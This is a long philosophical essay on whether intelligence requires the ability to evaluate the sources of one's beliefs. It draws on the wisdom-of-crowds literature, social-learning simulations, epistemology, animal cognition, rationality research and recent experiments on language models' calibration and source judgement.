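The votes and the confidence are identical for both questions, so any method that uses only these gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. The predictions differ because people expect a famous city to get yes votes whether or not it is the capital.

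Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where most people predicted fairly even splits, which left little room for surprise. Where they also measured confidence, the method made 24.2 percent fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The groups were small (25 dermatologists, for instance), so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

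The artworks show that people can rely on too much of the same information even when they don't copy one another. For a work priced at $100,000, the average art professional had about a 30 percent chance of correctly judging that it cost more than $30,000, but the majority was right only about 10 percent of the time. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and a vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of them chose it, instead of requiring half.

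The method can't produce information that nobody has. If all the available evidence points the wrong way, even ideal respondents will choose the wrong answer. Respondents can also cheat by predicting little support for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

A majority-view system could not use this method because it only stores answers. However, written sources contain rough equivalents of the predictions. A travel writer may note that most visitors assume the capital is Philadelphia, and a careful reader can infer that the writer knows the popular answer and rejects it. The majority-view system would count the guide only as one vote for Harrisburg.

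### The case for deferring to experts

So far the trouble has come from copying and shared ignorance. If the majority consists of experts, there is a much stronger case for following it, which Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, sets out. He imagines an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy, such as gun control, and would rather have no belief than a false one. This person could find out what most experts think and believe that, which Huemer calls Credulity. She could practise Skepticism by suspending judgement at once. Or she could practise Critical Thinking, which for Huemer means assessing the arguments herself and giving no weight to who endorses them. Teachers usually recommend Critical Thinking, but Huemer argues that for questions like these it is never the best choice:

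1. If you have one instrument that is right 80 percent of the time and another that is right 60 percent of the time, and can use only one, you should use the better one. This is still true if the worse one is your own eyesight.
2. Experts are intelligent and well informed and have spent a long time on the issue, while the ordinary person has no special advantage over them.
3. If the experts agree, thinking for yourself will either bring you to their view, which gains you nothing, or take you away from it, probably by mistake.
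4. If the experts disagree, then people with every advantage have failed to settle the matter, and you are unlikely to do better. You should suspend judgement.

He also raises a puzzle for teachers about a conscientious student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studies a question in moral philosophy, and tells his professor his conclusion. Few professors would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

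One compromise is to consult the experts and also think for yourself. Suppose the experts' verdict is 80 percent reliable, yours is 60 percent reliable, and the two are independent. If you agree with them, the probability that they are right rises to about 86 percent. If you disagree, it falls to about 73 percent. Your own thinking should therefore change how confident you are in their view, but not whether you accept it. Huemer replies that in practice people give their own impressions too much weight. Someone who sides with herself whenever she disagrees with the experts will be right only 60 percent of the time, and would have done better to defer to them without thinking about the question.

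Linda Zagzebski reaches a similar position in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) without telling people to set their own judgement aside. She holds that I am justified in believing something on another person's authority if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth this way than by working it out myself. The authority's belief then replaces my own reasons instead of being added to them. A patient who has chosen a good doctor shouldn't average the doctor's diagnosis with her own guess. But she has evaluated the doctor, whereas the majority-view system never evaluates its sources. Zagzebski's condition therefore resembles the evaluation requirement, though it is a condition for justified belief and not for intelligence.

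Huemer's argument is convincing for someone who already knows who the experts are and that they are reliable. To know that an instrument is 80 percent accurate, someone first has to compare its readings with cases in which the truth is known. Huemer defines his experts as well informed, but a real person first has to tell them from people who merely sound like experts. He accepts that Critical Thinking may be the better choice when there is good reason to believe that bias has kept the experts from examining the evidence properly.

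Huemer's argument also can't apply to everyone at once, since credulity is a good policy for the public only because some people don't follow it. He considers the objection that most experts on reasoning recommend Critical Thinking, so by his own advice ordinary people should reject his thesis. He answers that he is writing for the experts, who can't defer to expert opinion about his thesis until enough of them "have first evaluated my thesis on its merits".

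### A tournament for copiers

Biologists have tested a similar idea with computer simulations. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and received 104 entries.

The simulated world offered 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low, a few were high, and any of them could change from one round to the next. In each round an agent could *innovate*, which taught it a random new behaviour and that behaviour's exact payoff. It could *observe*, which gave it a possibly mistaken report of another agent's behaviour and its payoff. Or it could *exploit* a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score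 was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed all together.

The winner and the runner-up learned almost entirely by observing, although existing theory had predicted that the best strategies would mix copying with individual learning. The result surprised the organisers, because observing took as much time as innovating and was less accurate. In the first stage, agents learned no new behaviour from 53 percent of their observations, mostly because they already knew the behaviour they saw. Yet when the organisers altered the winning strategy so that it could only innovate, it finished last among the finalists.

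Copying did well because agents performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw a selection. Rendell and colleagues drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution. If the average payoff is 1, the best of five random draws from this distribution has an expected payoff of

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 2.28$$

Someone who copies an agent that has tried five behaviours and kept the best can expect more than twice the payoff of someone who tries a new behaviour at random. The copier doesn't need to know why the behaviour works. When the organisers changed the simulation so that observers no longer benefited from this selection, copying did badly.

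The tournament supports deference but provides little evidence about following majorities, because agents observed whoever happened to be performing and did not count how many others did the same thing. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* notes that the tournament left open whether it is better to copy successful individuals or the majority. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, an online quiz experiment with 225 people, those who copied more scored higher when they could see how successful or how widely copied others were. Without that information, the estimated benefit was smaller and may have been zero. This modest difference suggests that copying helps more when people can tell whom to copy.

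The strategies that won the tournament also depended on discoveries made by agents using the strategies they beat. Rendell and colleagues found that the better a strategy did in competition, the lower the average payoff tended to be in a population that used only that strategy. Without other strategies in the population, those that learned only by copying could keep their payoffs high only if copying errors occasionally introduced a new behaviour.

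A second tournament, with 51 entries, made this dependence clearer. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) let agents spend time improving a behaviour they already knew. Doing so generally did not benefit the agent that made the improvement, because that agent lost time and others could copy the result. The four best entries did improve behaviours, but only under restricted conditions. They also tested a blind copier, which observed once and then repeated what it had seen for the rest of its life. It did worse than strategies that improved behaviours selectively when agents had made few improvements, but once they had improved their behaviours a great deal, it could spread through a population of those strategies because almost anything it copied was good.

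### Somebody has to check

Huemer's argument and the tournaments both support the conclusion that deference can be very reliable, sometimes more reliable than thinking for oneself, but only if somebody has checked what the majority believes. Huemer's experts check by examining arguments, while the agents in the tournaments only had to try things and see what worked. A community may therefore acquire sound beliefs about which plants are poisonous even if none of its members is good at judging evidence. It is less likely to get the date of a church fire right this way, because nobody suffers for getting the date wrong.

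Not everyone has to check beliefs for themselves. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* describes Rogers' paradox, a puzzle long known to biologists, as the finding that learning from others is not necessarily better than learning alone. Copying works well when copiers are rare. As they become common, fewer agents notice that the world has changed, and the copiers increasingly copy one another's outdated behaviour. One solution is a "critical learner", which copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. According to *Model 19*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, such learners out-compete both agents that only copy and agents that never do. Checking this way takes little effort, provided that the learner can recognise when a copied behaviour has failed.

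An outsider often can't repeat the experts' work, but may be able to judge whether someone did it. Boaz Miller offers a test in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). He points out that researchers can agree because they share a bias or a common enemy. He argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and he gives three conditions for this. The researchers must share standards of evidence, so that their agreement is not just verbal. Different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. And the researchers must be socially diverse, which makes a shared bias less likely. The evidence for the earth's age fits the second condition well, because radioactive elements that decay at very different rates give similar dates. A diverse community can still share a mistake, but a layperson can apply at least some of Miller's test.

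The majority-view system's answers will be about as good as people's on subjects that people have checked carefully, but may be no better than rumour on others. The system can't distinguish between these subjects. It may also make its own sources worse. Suppose its documents favour one answer by 55 to 45, and a thousand people ask it the question and publish its answer. The next time it counts, the majority will be 1,055 to 45, although nobody has looked at any new evidence.

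## Whether intelligence requires evaluating how one's beliefs were formed

The majority-view system will sometimes give bad answers because it can't identify which subjects people have checked. Defenders of the evaluation requirement think this inability also makes it unintelligent. How plausible that is depends on what they mean by "evaluating", which could be anything from looking in a cupboard again to writing a book on historical method.

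### Four grades of evaluation

The least demanding grade is *revision*, changing a belief when the evidence changes. Someone who believes there are tomatoes in the pantry will stop believing this when she looks and finds none. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, point out that she can do this without thinking about what her evidence is or how strong it is.

*Adjusting trust* means relying less on a source after it has been wrong. In another of their examples, a new colleague, Sam, says he will be at the meeting, join everyone for lunch and send a document, but does none of these. People soon stop believing him when he announces his plans.

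*Calibration* means matching confidence to how often one is right. When a well-calibrated person makes claims with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are true.

*Reflection* means asking whether one's methods deserve trust. A historian might realise that she has relied on court records, in which poor people appear mostly when someone has accused them of something. The problem is how she chose her documents, rather than a fault in any one of them.

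| | Revision | Adjusting trust | Calibration | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | No | No | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear | No |
| Child of four | Yes | Probably | Weak | Hardly |
| Majority-view system | Yes, if the count changes | No | Only by luck | No |
| Historian | Yes | Yes | Fairly good | Yes |

A thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, but this is not revision, because no other kind of evidence can count against the reading. If the needle sticks at 20 degrees, frost on the window does not change the reading.

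The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up at the branches, unaware that the cat has swerved into a maple. If the dog then sees the cat in the maple, it will run there. A dog may also stop chasing balls for a person who keeps pretending to throw them, though it may simply have learned to associate that person with disappointment.

The same doubt applies to research on children. In a 2004 experiment that Melis and Blakey describe, children of three and four heard one adult name familiar objects correctly while another made mistakes, such as calling a shoe a ball. Most could say who had been wrong, and those children accepted the reliable adult's name for an unfamiliar object in 67 percent of trials. Melis and Blakey accept that association could explain this too. Children become able to give reasons later. In a 2020 study, children of four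 and five already preferred informants who had checked their information, but children of six and seven were better at saying why.

The majority-view system changes its answer when new documents change which view is in the majority. But if someone proves that a document is wrong about everything else, the system still gives it full weight. If the system reports the size of the majority as its confidence, it will be well calibrated only on subjects where that size happens to match how often the majority is right. It would report 92 percent confidence in a date for the church fire that is almost certainly wrong.

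Meeting a higher grade does not always mean meeting the lower ones. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster can announce a 30 percent chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated without ever looking at the sky. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a system evaluates anything, and a system can revise a belief without considering how it arose. That leaves two versions of the evaluation requirement. The *modest version* requires an intelligent system to be able to adjust its trust in its sources, and the *demanding version* requires it to be able to reflect on its methods.

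### The argument from shared errors

The best argument for the requirement starts from the fact that sources can all make the same mistake:

1. An intelligent believer can correct its errors.
2. When all its sources share an error, it can find that error only by assessing the sources.
3. So an intelligent believer can assess its sources.

Premise 1 is attractive because we doubt the intelligence of someone who keeps making the same mistake. The argument works only if the premise means that an intelligent believer can correct at least some of the errors its sources share. It can't mean that the believer can correct every error, since some errors leave no trace. If it means only that the believer can correct some errors, the conclusion doesn't follow, because those might not include any of the shared ones. The required claim is plausible for people, who take most of their beliefs from others,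 but less plausible for an octopus, which doesn't learn by being told things.

Premise 2 is also too strong as it stands. If every source gives 105621 as the answer to Turing's sum, a system can add the numbers again. But if it counts its own result as just one more source against a hundred others, it will keep the wrong answer. To correct the error, it must give a calculation more weight than any number of repetitions. Either a designer set that weighting in advance, or the system has to work it out by assessing its sources. Premise 2 is most convincing where nobody can check the answer directly, as with events known only from written accounts.

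Even if the argument works, it supports only the modest version. Supporting the demanding version requires applying the argument to methods as well. A historian who carefully weighs every court record will still misjudge the poor, and she can find this error only by asking whether court records were the right source.

### Sosa's archer

Three philosophers offer support for the requirement, though none of them was writing mainly about intelligence. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal from reflective knowledge. Carter and McKenna explain his distinction in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge* with the example of a skilled archer, Diana. Her shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows her skill, and *apt* if it hits the target because of her skill. If one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

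Animal knowledge is apt belief, a belief that is true because the believer formed it competently. Reflective knowledge also requires a second competence, the ability to judge when the first will work. In Sosa's recent writing, this second competence must guide the belief. For instance, if Diana, an archer, has reason to distrust her eyesight, she must treat that as a reason to doubt what she sees. In an interview with Marshall in *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa compares animal knowledge to a long shot that Diana takes in the dark while drunk. Even if her skill carries the arrow to the target, she chose the shot badly.

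The majority-view system chooses its shots badly in this way because it answers every question. It also resembles Barney, a standard example in this literature, who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. Sosa grants that Barney has animal knowledge that he is looking at a barn, but not reflective knowledge, because he wouldn't have noticed if the barn had been fake. Similarly, when the majority-view system gives a correct answer on a subject that people have carefully checked, it wouldn't have detected the difference if they hadn't checked.

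But Sosa only ranks reflective knowledge above animal knowledge. He doesn't deny that animal knowledge is knowledge, or that those who have only animal knowledge are intelligent. He also doesn't think reflective knowledge always takes conscious thought, since a person can have it by rightly taking it for granted that conditions are normal. He compares gaining knowledge reflectively to reaching a prize "guided by one's own intelligence, information, and deliberation". This makes reflection one use of intelligence, whereas the demanding version needs reflection to be necessary for intelligence.

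### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge writes about critical reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* explains as reasoning while aware of one's reasons as reasons. Suppose a juror notices that he believes a witness mainly because she has a reassuring voice. To discount the voice, he has to know that he believes her and that the voice is affecting him.

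In *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reconstructs Burge's argument that critical reasoning involves self-knowledge. On his reconstruction, critical reasoning makes people's reasoning more rational because it gives them some control over it, and it would not do so if it did not involve knowledge of their own attitudes.

Byrd replies that feeling in control is different from being in control. People often reason badly about politics while feeling fully in control, and the juror may feel that he has set the voice aside when he hasn't. Byrd also doubts that reflection makes people more rational in general, rather than only in some fields or for some people.

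Even if Burge is right that a being that reasons critically must be able to think about its own thoughts, it doesn't follow that every intelligent being reasons critically. His other views also make him hard to cite in support of that claim. According to the review *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he rejects as "hyper-intellectualistic" the demand that people be able to give reasons for whatever they know, because it would mean that young children and the higher animals know nothing.

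### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson's view would support the requirement most, since he held that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and am surprised to find nothing. Davidson thought that to be surprised, I must notice that my earlier belief was false, as well as change my belief. He also thought that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, so every believer needs the concept of a belief as something that can be true or false. He added that only language could supply this concept. Two speakers who talk about the same object can find that they disagree about it, and so learn that the facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

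If Davidson was right, every believer can think "I was wrong", and the majority-view system, which can't, has no beliefs. But he put the word "argument" in quotation marks and admitted that he didn't know how to show that language was the only route to the idea of objective truth. One can also doubt his claim about surprise, since a creature might regularly change its mind without ever noticing.

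A person can also realise they were wrong without asking what caused the mistake. A child who is astonished to find a box empty may not think about who told her there was a toy in it. Davidson also did not think that creatures without beliefs were stupid. He allowed that they could tell shapes and colours apart, learn, and apply what they had learned to new cases in ways that kept them alive.

### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken-sexer

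Philosophers have imagined several people who reliably form true beliefs without any idea how. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know he is one and has no evidence for or against clairvoyance. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks it is irrational of Norman to accept this belief, because from Norman's own point of view it is only a hunch. BonJour concludes that the belief is unjustified, and so Norman doesn't know where the President is. This doesn't show that Norman lacks intelligence, since he could still be a brilliant engineer. But it would count against his intelligence if his friends asked how he could possibly know and he couldn't understand why they were asking.

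In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the correct figure, which he accepts without wondering why. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct thoughts about the temperature but doesn't know what it is, so the case is about knowledge. Nobody would call Truetemp unintelligent. His device is much like a wall thermometer, but if it jammed at 40 degrees in January, he would shiver and begin to wonder about the reading. The case therefore somewhat supports the idea that intelligence involves being able to correct errors, though that might only require revising beliefs, without evaluating how they were formed.

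Real chicken-sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the version philosophers discuss, a chicken-sexer does this quickly and accurately but can't say how, or thinks she goes by sight when she really goes by smell. Many people are willing to say that she *knows* which chicks are male. This verdict is the opposite of Lehrer's, but it is also about knowledge. It doesn't establish whether she is intelligent, any more than skill at addition would.

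The chick sexer's record distinguishes her from Norman and Truetemp. She learned from someone who corrected her mistakes, and she can point to thousands of chicks that she sorted correctly. So she can assess her method without knowing how it works. This kind of assessment should satisfy the evaluation requirement, because hardly anyone can explain how their memory works, although most people have a fair idea of when to trust it.

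### Kornblith's objections

Hilary Kornblith has long argued that philosophers expect too much of reflection. One of his objections is that requiring it leads to a regress. If a belief is justified only when the believer has reflected on its basis and judged it to be sound, then that judgement, which is also a belief, requires further reflection, and so on without end. Similarly, if intelligence requires a system to assess its beliefs, it seems to require the system to assess those assessments too.

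Defenders of this requirement can reply that it demands only the ability to evaluate how one's beliefs were formed. Melis and Blakey note that philosophers who insist on reflection usually accept that adults form many beliefs automatically, as long as they can ask afterwards whether they had good reasons. Being able to evaluate any belief doesn't require evaluating them all, just as being able to visit any house in a city doesn't require visiting every one.

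This avoids the endless task, but Kornblith can still ask why the last, unexamined judgement deserves any more trust than the original belief did. A second look seems to help when it brings in different information. An auditor who compares an invoice with the bank's records may discover a fraud even if nobody audits the auditor, but one who only rereads the invoice will not, however senior he is.

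Kornblith's other objection is empirical. As Carter and McKenna report it, people are bad at identifying what causes their beliefs. For instance, the colours of campaign materials affect how trustworthy people think a politician is, and party colours can't explain the effect. When people reflect on why they trust someone, they confidently produce good reasons instead of discovering such influences. Kornblith writes that in many cases reflection is "an exercise in self-congratulation" that does nothing to make their beliefs more accurate.

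Carter and McKenna think he exaggerates, and mention three findings that the philosopher Declan Smithies cites in favour of reflection. In a 1962 study, people solved problems better when they put their reasoning into words. In a 2007 study, deliberation stopped people from giving more money to identifiable victims, though it didn't lead them to give more to anonymous ones. Other research found that reflecting on traumatic experiences was good for people's health. Only the 1962 study is clearly about getting answers right. Carter and McKenna conclude that reflection sometimes helps, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

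Kornblith's evidence also counts against some kinds of evaluation more than others. The review *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his objections as directed at introspection. They apply to a voter who looks into her own mind to find out why she trusts a candidate. A historian who compares two chronicles for shared mistakes may be biased in choosing which chronicles to check, but she can find the mistakes without any special insight into herself.

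Carter and McKenna also reconstruct Kornblith's argument that an agent that is as reliable as possible and never reflects could be cognitively ideal. They answer that it would lack truths about its own beliefs, and perhaps understanding as well. This agent is a problem for the argument from shared errors, because a being that made no errors would have none to correct. If it could be intelligent, then fallible beings need evaluation, but intelligence as such does not require it. Defenders of the requirement could accept this and add that every intelligent being we have met is fallible.

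### Chimpanzees and babies

A chimpanzee that works out where someone has hidden food seems intelligent, and so does a baby who pulls a blanket to bring a toy within reach. If neither can evaluate how its beliefs were formed, then intelligence doesn't require that ability. Defenders of the requirement can deny that the chimpanzee and the baby are intelligent, which few people will believe, or argue that animals and small children evaluate how their beliefs were formed more than we think.

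Recent experiments give the second reply some support. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about which of two boxes held a reward. *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking*, a summary by Projeto GAP, describes two conditions. In one, the chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box (weak evidence) and made a choice, then saw into the other box through a glass pane (strong evidence) and chose again. The other condition reversed the order. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger and keep it when the new evidence was weaker.

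A conference talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives results for two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees. In both, the difference was very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < .001). The talk also describes an experiment with 22 chimpanzees that comes closer to testing source evaluation. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a location after seeing food there through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so the chimpanzee had probably seen only the picture. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a location because of a rattling sound, and the experimenter revealed a stone that could have made it. The chimpanzees switched to the other location more often in these cases than when the experimenter revealed a transparent screen or a leaf, neither of which could account for what they had seen or heard.

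In another experiment, also with 22 chimpanzees, a competitor chose the opposite location. The subjects changed their choice more often when only the competitor had good evidence than when only they did. If the result holds, they considered whether another animal was in a position to know. But the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = .043), so the experiment needs repeating.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "metacognitively", by representing and weighing it as evidence. Their response to the stone, at least, has a simpler explanation. Suppose food is initially equally likely to be in either of two locations, and a rattle is nine times as likely from a location with food as from one without. The rattle makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the location it came from. Once the stone appears, a rattle is equally likely with or without food, so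 the odds return to 1 to 1. An animal that tracked these odds would switch more often after seeing the stone, even if it thought only about food and stones, and not about evidence.

Melis and Blakey would probably give this distinction less weight. They argue that there is no sharp break between responding to evidence and thinking about it. Someone who believes Sam will be at a meeting, and then at lunch, because Sam said so, corrects one belief each time Sam is absent. Noticing that the corrected beliefs all came from Sam takes only an ordinary generalisation, like "dogs bark". But anyone who then doubts Sam's next announcement has picked out a piece of evidence and judged it likely to mislead, which is already a simple form of reflection. If Melis and Blakey are right, four-year-olds, and perhaps apes, may be able to meet the modest version of the requirement. The baby with the blanket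 remains a counterexample, unless one says that the baby isn't intelligent yet.

The demanding version is much less plausible, because nobody thinks that chimpanzees ask whether their methods of finding food deserve trust. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, suggests that animals occupy "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can have reasons for what they do in one setting without being able to carry those reasons over to others. Defenders could say that this is only a lesser degree of intelligence, but then reflection is required only for a high degree of intelligence. Melis and Blakey observe that even philosophers who think rationality requires reflection can accept that animals act intelligently.

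### Learning from feedback

A system can also correct shared errors without examining its sources, as long as something tells it when it is wrong. Suppose a system forecasts the weather in a bay from twelve newspapers and two fishermen. Each source starts with a weight of 1, and the system halves the weight of any source that turns out to be wrong. The newspapers all print the same agency's forecast. On three days the agency is wrong and the fishermen are right. The weight of the newspapers together falls to

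$$12 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 1.5$$

The fishermen still have a combined weight of 2, so they outvote the newspapers from now on. The system now avoids an error that twelve of its fourteen sources shared, without ever detecting that the twelve were copying one agency.

If the weights count as an assessment of the sources, a few lines of code are enough to meet the modest version's requirement, and nobody would call a program intelligent just because it contained those lines. The modest version could still be true, since a necessary condition can be easy to satisfy, but meeting it would be little evidence of intelligence. If the weights don't count as an assessment, premise 2 of the argument from shared errors is false wherever there is good feedback.

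Feedback on a weather forecast arrives the next day, but there is no feedback on the date of a church fire, and feedback on forecasts about the next century comes too late. Feedback can also contain the error it should correct, as when a teacher marks pupils' answers using the guidebook that misled them. In such cases a system has to notice that its sources have a common origin, or that they had no way of knowing what they claim. The argument from shared errors therefore gives good reason to think that these subjects require source evaluation, but little reason to think that intelligence in general does.

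### Stanovich's proposal

The psychologist Keith Stanovich would treat this kind of evaluation as part of rationality rather than intelligence. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), he, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that intelligence tests measure important things about thinking but don't directly measure rationality, which they say includes adopting appropriate goals. On their view, someone who never questions where her opinions came from may be irrational and still have a very high IQ.

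If that is right, rationality and intelligence should often differ within the same person. *What intelligence tests miss*, published in the British Psychological Society's *The Psychologist*, gives correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence and performance on each test share only 4 to 12 percent of their variation. But Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a much stronger connection. They estimated the common ability behind several rationality tests, which reduces the effect of errors in any single test. This ability had a correlation of 0.54 with general intelligence, or about 29 percent of the variation. They also found that it lay behind only some of the rationality tests, so "rationality" may be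 several things.

*Myside bias* is the tendency to favour one's own side when looking for evidence or weighing it. In one study that Stanovich and colleagues describe, participants read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4 percent thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same facts about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51.4 percent thought Germany should ban it. The gap was just as large among participants whose intelligence was above the sample's average as among the rest.

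Other studies had similar results. Stanovich and West ran two experiments with over 1,400 university students, according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*. They examined opinions that tend to go with people's circumstances, such as smokers' views on second-hand smoke. They found myside bias on 15 issues, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them. In a later experiment, which Hale (2010) quotes, bias was uncorrelated with scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. When Toplak and Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against a proposal, those with higher cognitive ability were no less one-sided. Students who had been at university longer were less biased, perhaps because of their education.

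Almost all the participants were students, who differ less in intelligence than the population does, and this makes correlations look smaller. If *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the spread of scores among students divided by the spread in the population, the correlation among students is about

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the population correlation is 0.30 and students vary half as much as everyone else, *r′* is about 0.16. A study of several hundred students would normally detect a correlation of that size, so the narrow range probably doesn't explain results close to zero. A bigger problem may be that myside bias isn't a stable trait. Toplak and Stanovich suggested that some beliefs produce more of it than others, whoever holds them. If the same person is biased about abortion and fair about tuition fees, there may be no general level of bias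 for intelligence to correlate with.

Stanovich and colleagues also found that whether more intelligent people reason better about such questions depends heavily on the instructions. In some experiments, participants were told to judge whether a conclusion followed logically from premises such as "All things that are smoked are good for the health", and to ignore whether the premises were true. More intelligent participants were better at this. The connection disappeared in experiments where participants weren't told to set their opinions aside. So intelligence seems to help people set a belief aside when asked, but not to think of doing it themselves.

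This matters because the requirement is only that an intelligent being be able to evaluate how its beliefs were formed. The studies are good evidence against the idea that intelligent people habitually examine their own opinions, but not against the requirement, because all the participants presumably had the ability to some degree. Similarly, hand size may be unrelated to skill among professional pianists, but that wouldn't show that people can play without hands.

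Stanovich's proposal also depends on using "intelligence" to mean what the tests measure. Someone who thinks the tests leave out part of intelligence can accept all his data and still count evaluation as one of the missing parts. That disagreement is mostly about what the word means. But the data show that a person can be very good at solving problems and no better than average at noticing when they are being unfair to the other side.

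## What experiments show about language models judging sources and their own answers

The majority-view system can't evaluate its sources by definition, but whether real language models can is a question for experiments. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most sweeping negative answer. It argues that a language model has no internal means of forming, testing or revising beliefs, so plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. The paper calls this condition "Epistemia" and says it also affects users, who feel that they know something without having judged it.

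Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare seven stages of human judgement with what a language model does. People start from what they perceive, while a model starts from text, or from images and sound that another component has already turned into numbers. People remember particular events and have an intuitive grasp of how objects and minds behave, while a model has statistics about words. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models have the motives, causal models and values that people have. They also write that models "lack metacognition entirely", and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, is the stage most relevant to the evaluation requirement.

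### Which parts of this are testable

Some of these claims predict how models will behave. If models rely on which words occur together rather than on what causes what, they should do worse on causal relationships that are new to them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did substantially worse on such relationships.

Their claim about metacognition can also be partly tested. They argue that people can refrain from judging, whereas a model must always predict a next token. This is true, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know." They answer that a model expressing doubt is only producing a familiar phrase, with no internal signal of uncertainty behind it. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and says it is unsure about 30 of its answers. If the phrase is only a manner of speaking, about 30 percent of the answers should be wrong both with and without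 it. If 20 of the 30 unsure answers are wrong, and only 10 of the other 70, the phrase helps predict the model's errors.

The model might still have learned only that people express doubt about medieval bishops and not about capital cities. It would then be judging the topic rather than its own knowledge. To check this, experimenters could ask a second model to predict the first one's errors from the questions alone. If the first model predicts its own errors better than the second does, it is probably using information that isn't in the questions.

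Part of the sceptical case is a formal argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens, in which the model picks each step according to its probabilities for the next token. They conclude that this process distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones. However, the description doesn't specify how the model arrives at the probabilities. The model can't have stored a separate set for every possible text, because there are too many texts, just as there were too many conversations for Block's table. If the text so far is a long sum and the next tokens are its answer, the description fits a program that does the addition as well as one that guesses.

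The rest of the thesis is harder to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and its confidence is calibrated, so no experiment on answers alone could count against it. They may mean that nothing inside the models performs evaluation, which researchers could investigate by examining them. Or they may mean that nothing a language model does would count as evaluation, which is closer to a choice about how to define "evaluation".

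In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by contrast, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent without requiring it to question its own beliefs. They acknowledge a dispute about whether AI systems are epistemic agents in the narrow sense, which involves such questioning. Their definition covers any system that pursues goals, such as gaining knowledge, without sustained human input and actively shapes what is available for others to know. They think such a system can produce justified answers without understanding truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably. The same model could therefore count as an epistemic agent for Marchal and colleagues but not for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, even if both groups agreed about every experiment.

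### Rating news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate news outlets and compared their ratings with those of experts and other people. All followed the same structured procedure. An earlier version, from February 2025, covered 2,302 outlets and took its expert ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, two organisations that assess the reliability of news sites. The models named in that version are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

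The models often agreed with the experts, but Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on word associations and general statistical expectations rather than the criteria experts apply.

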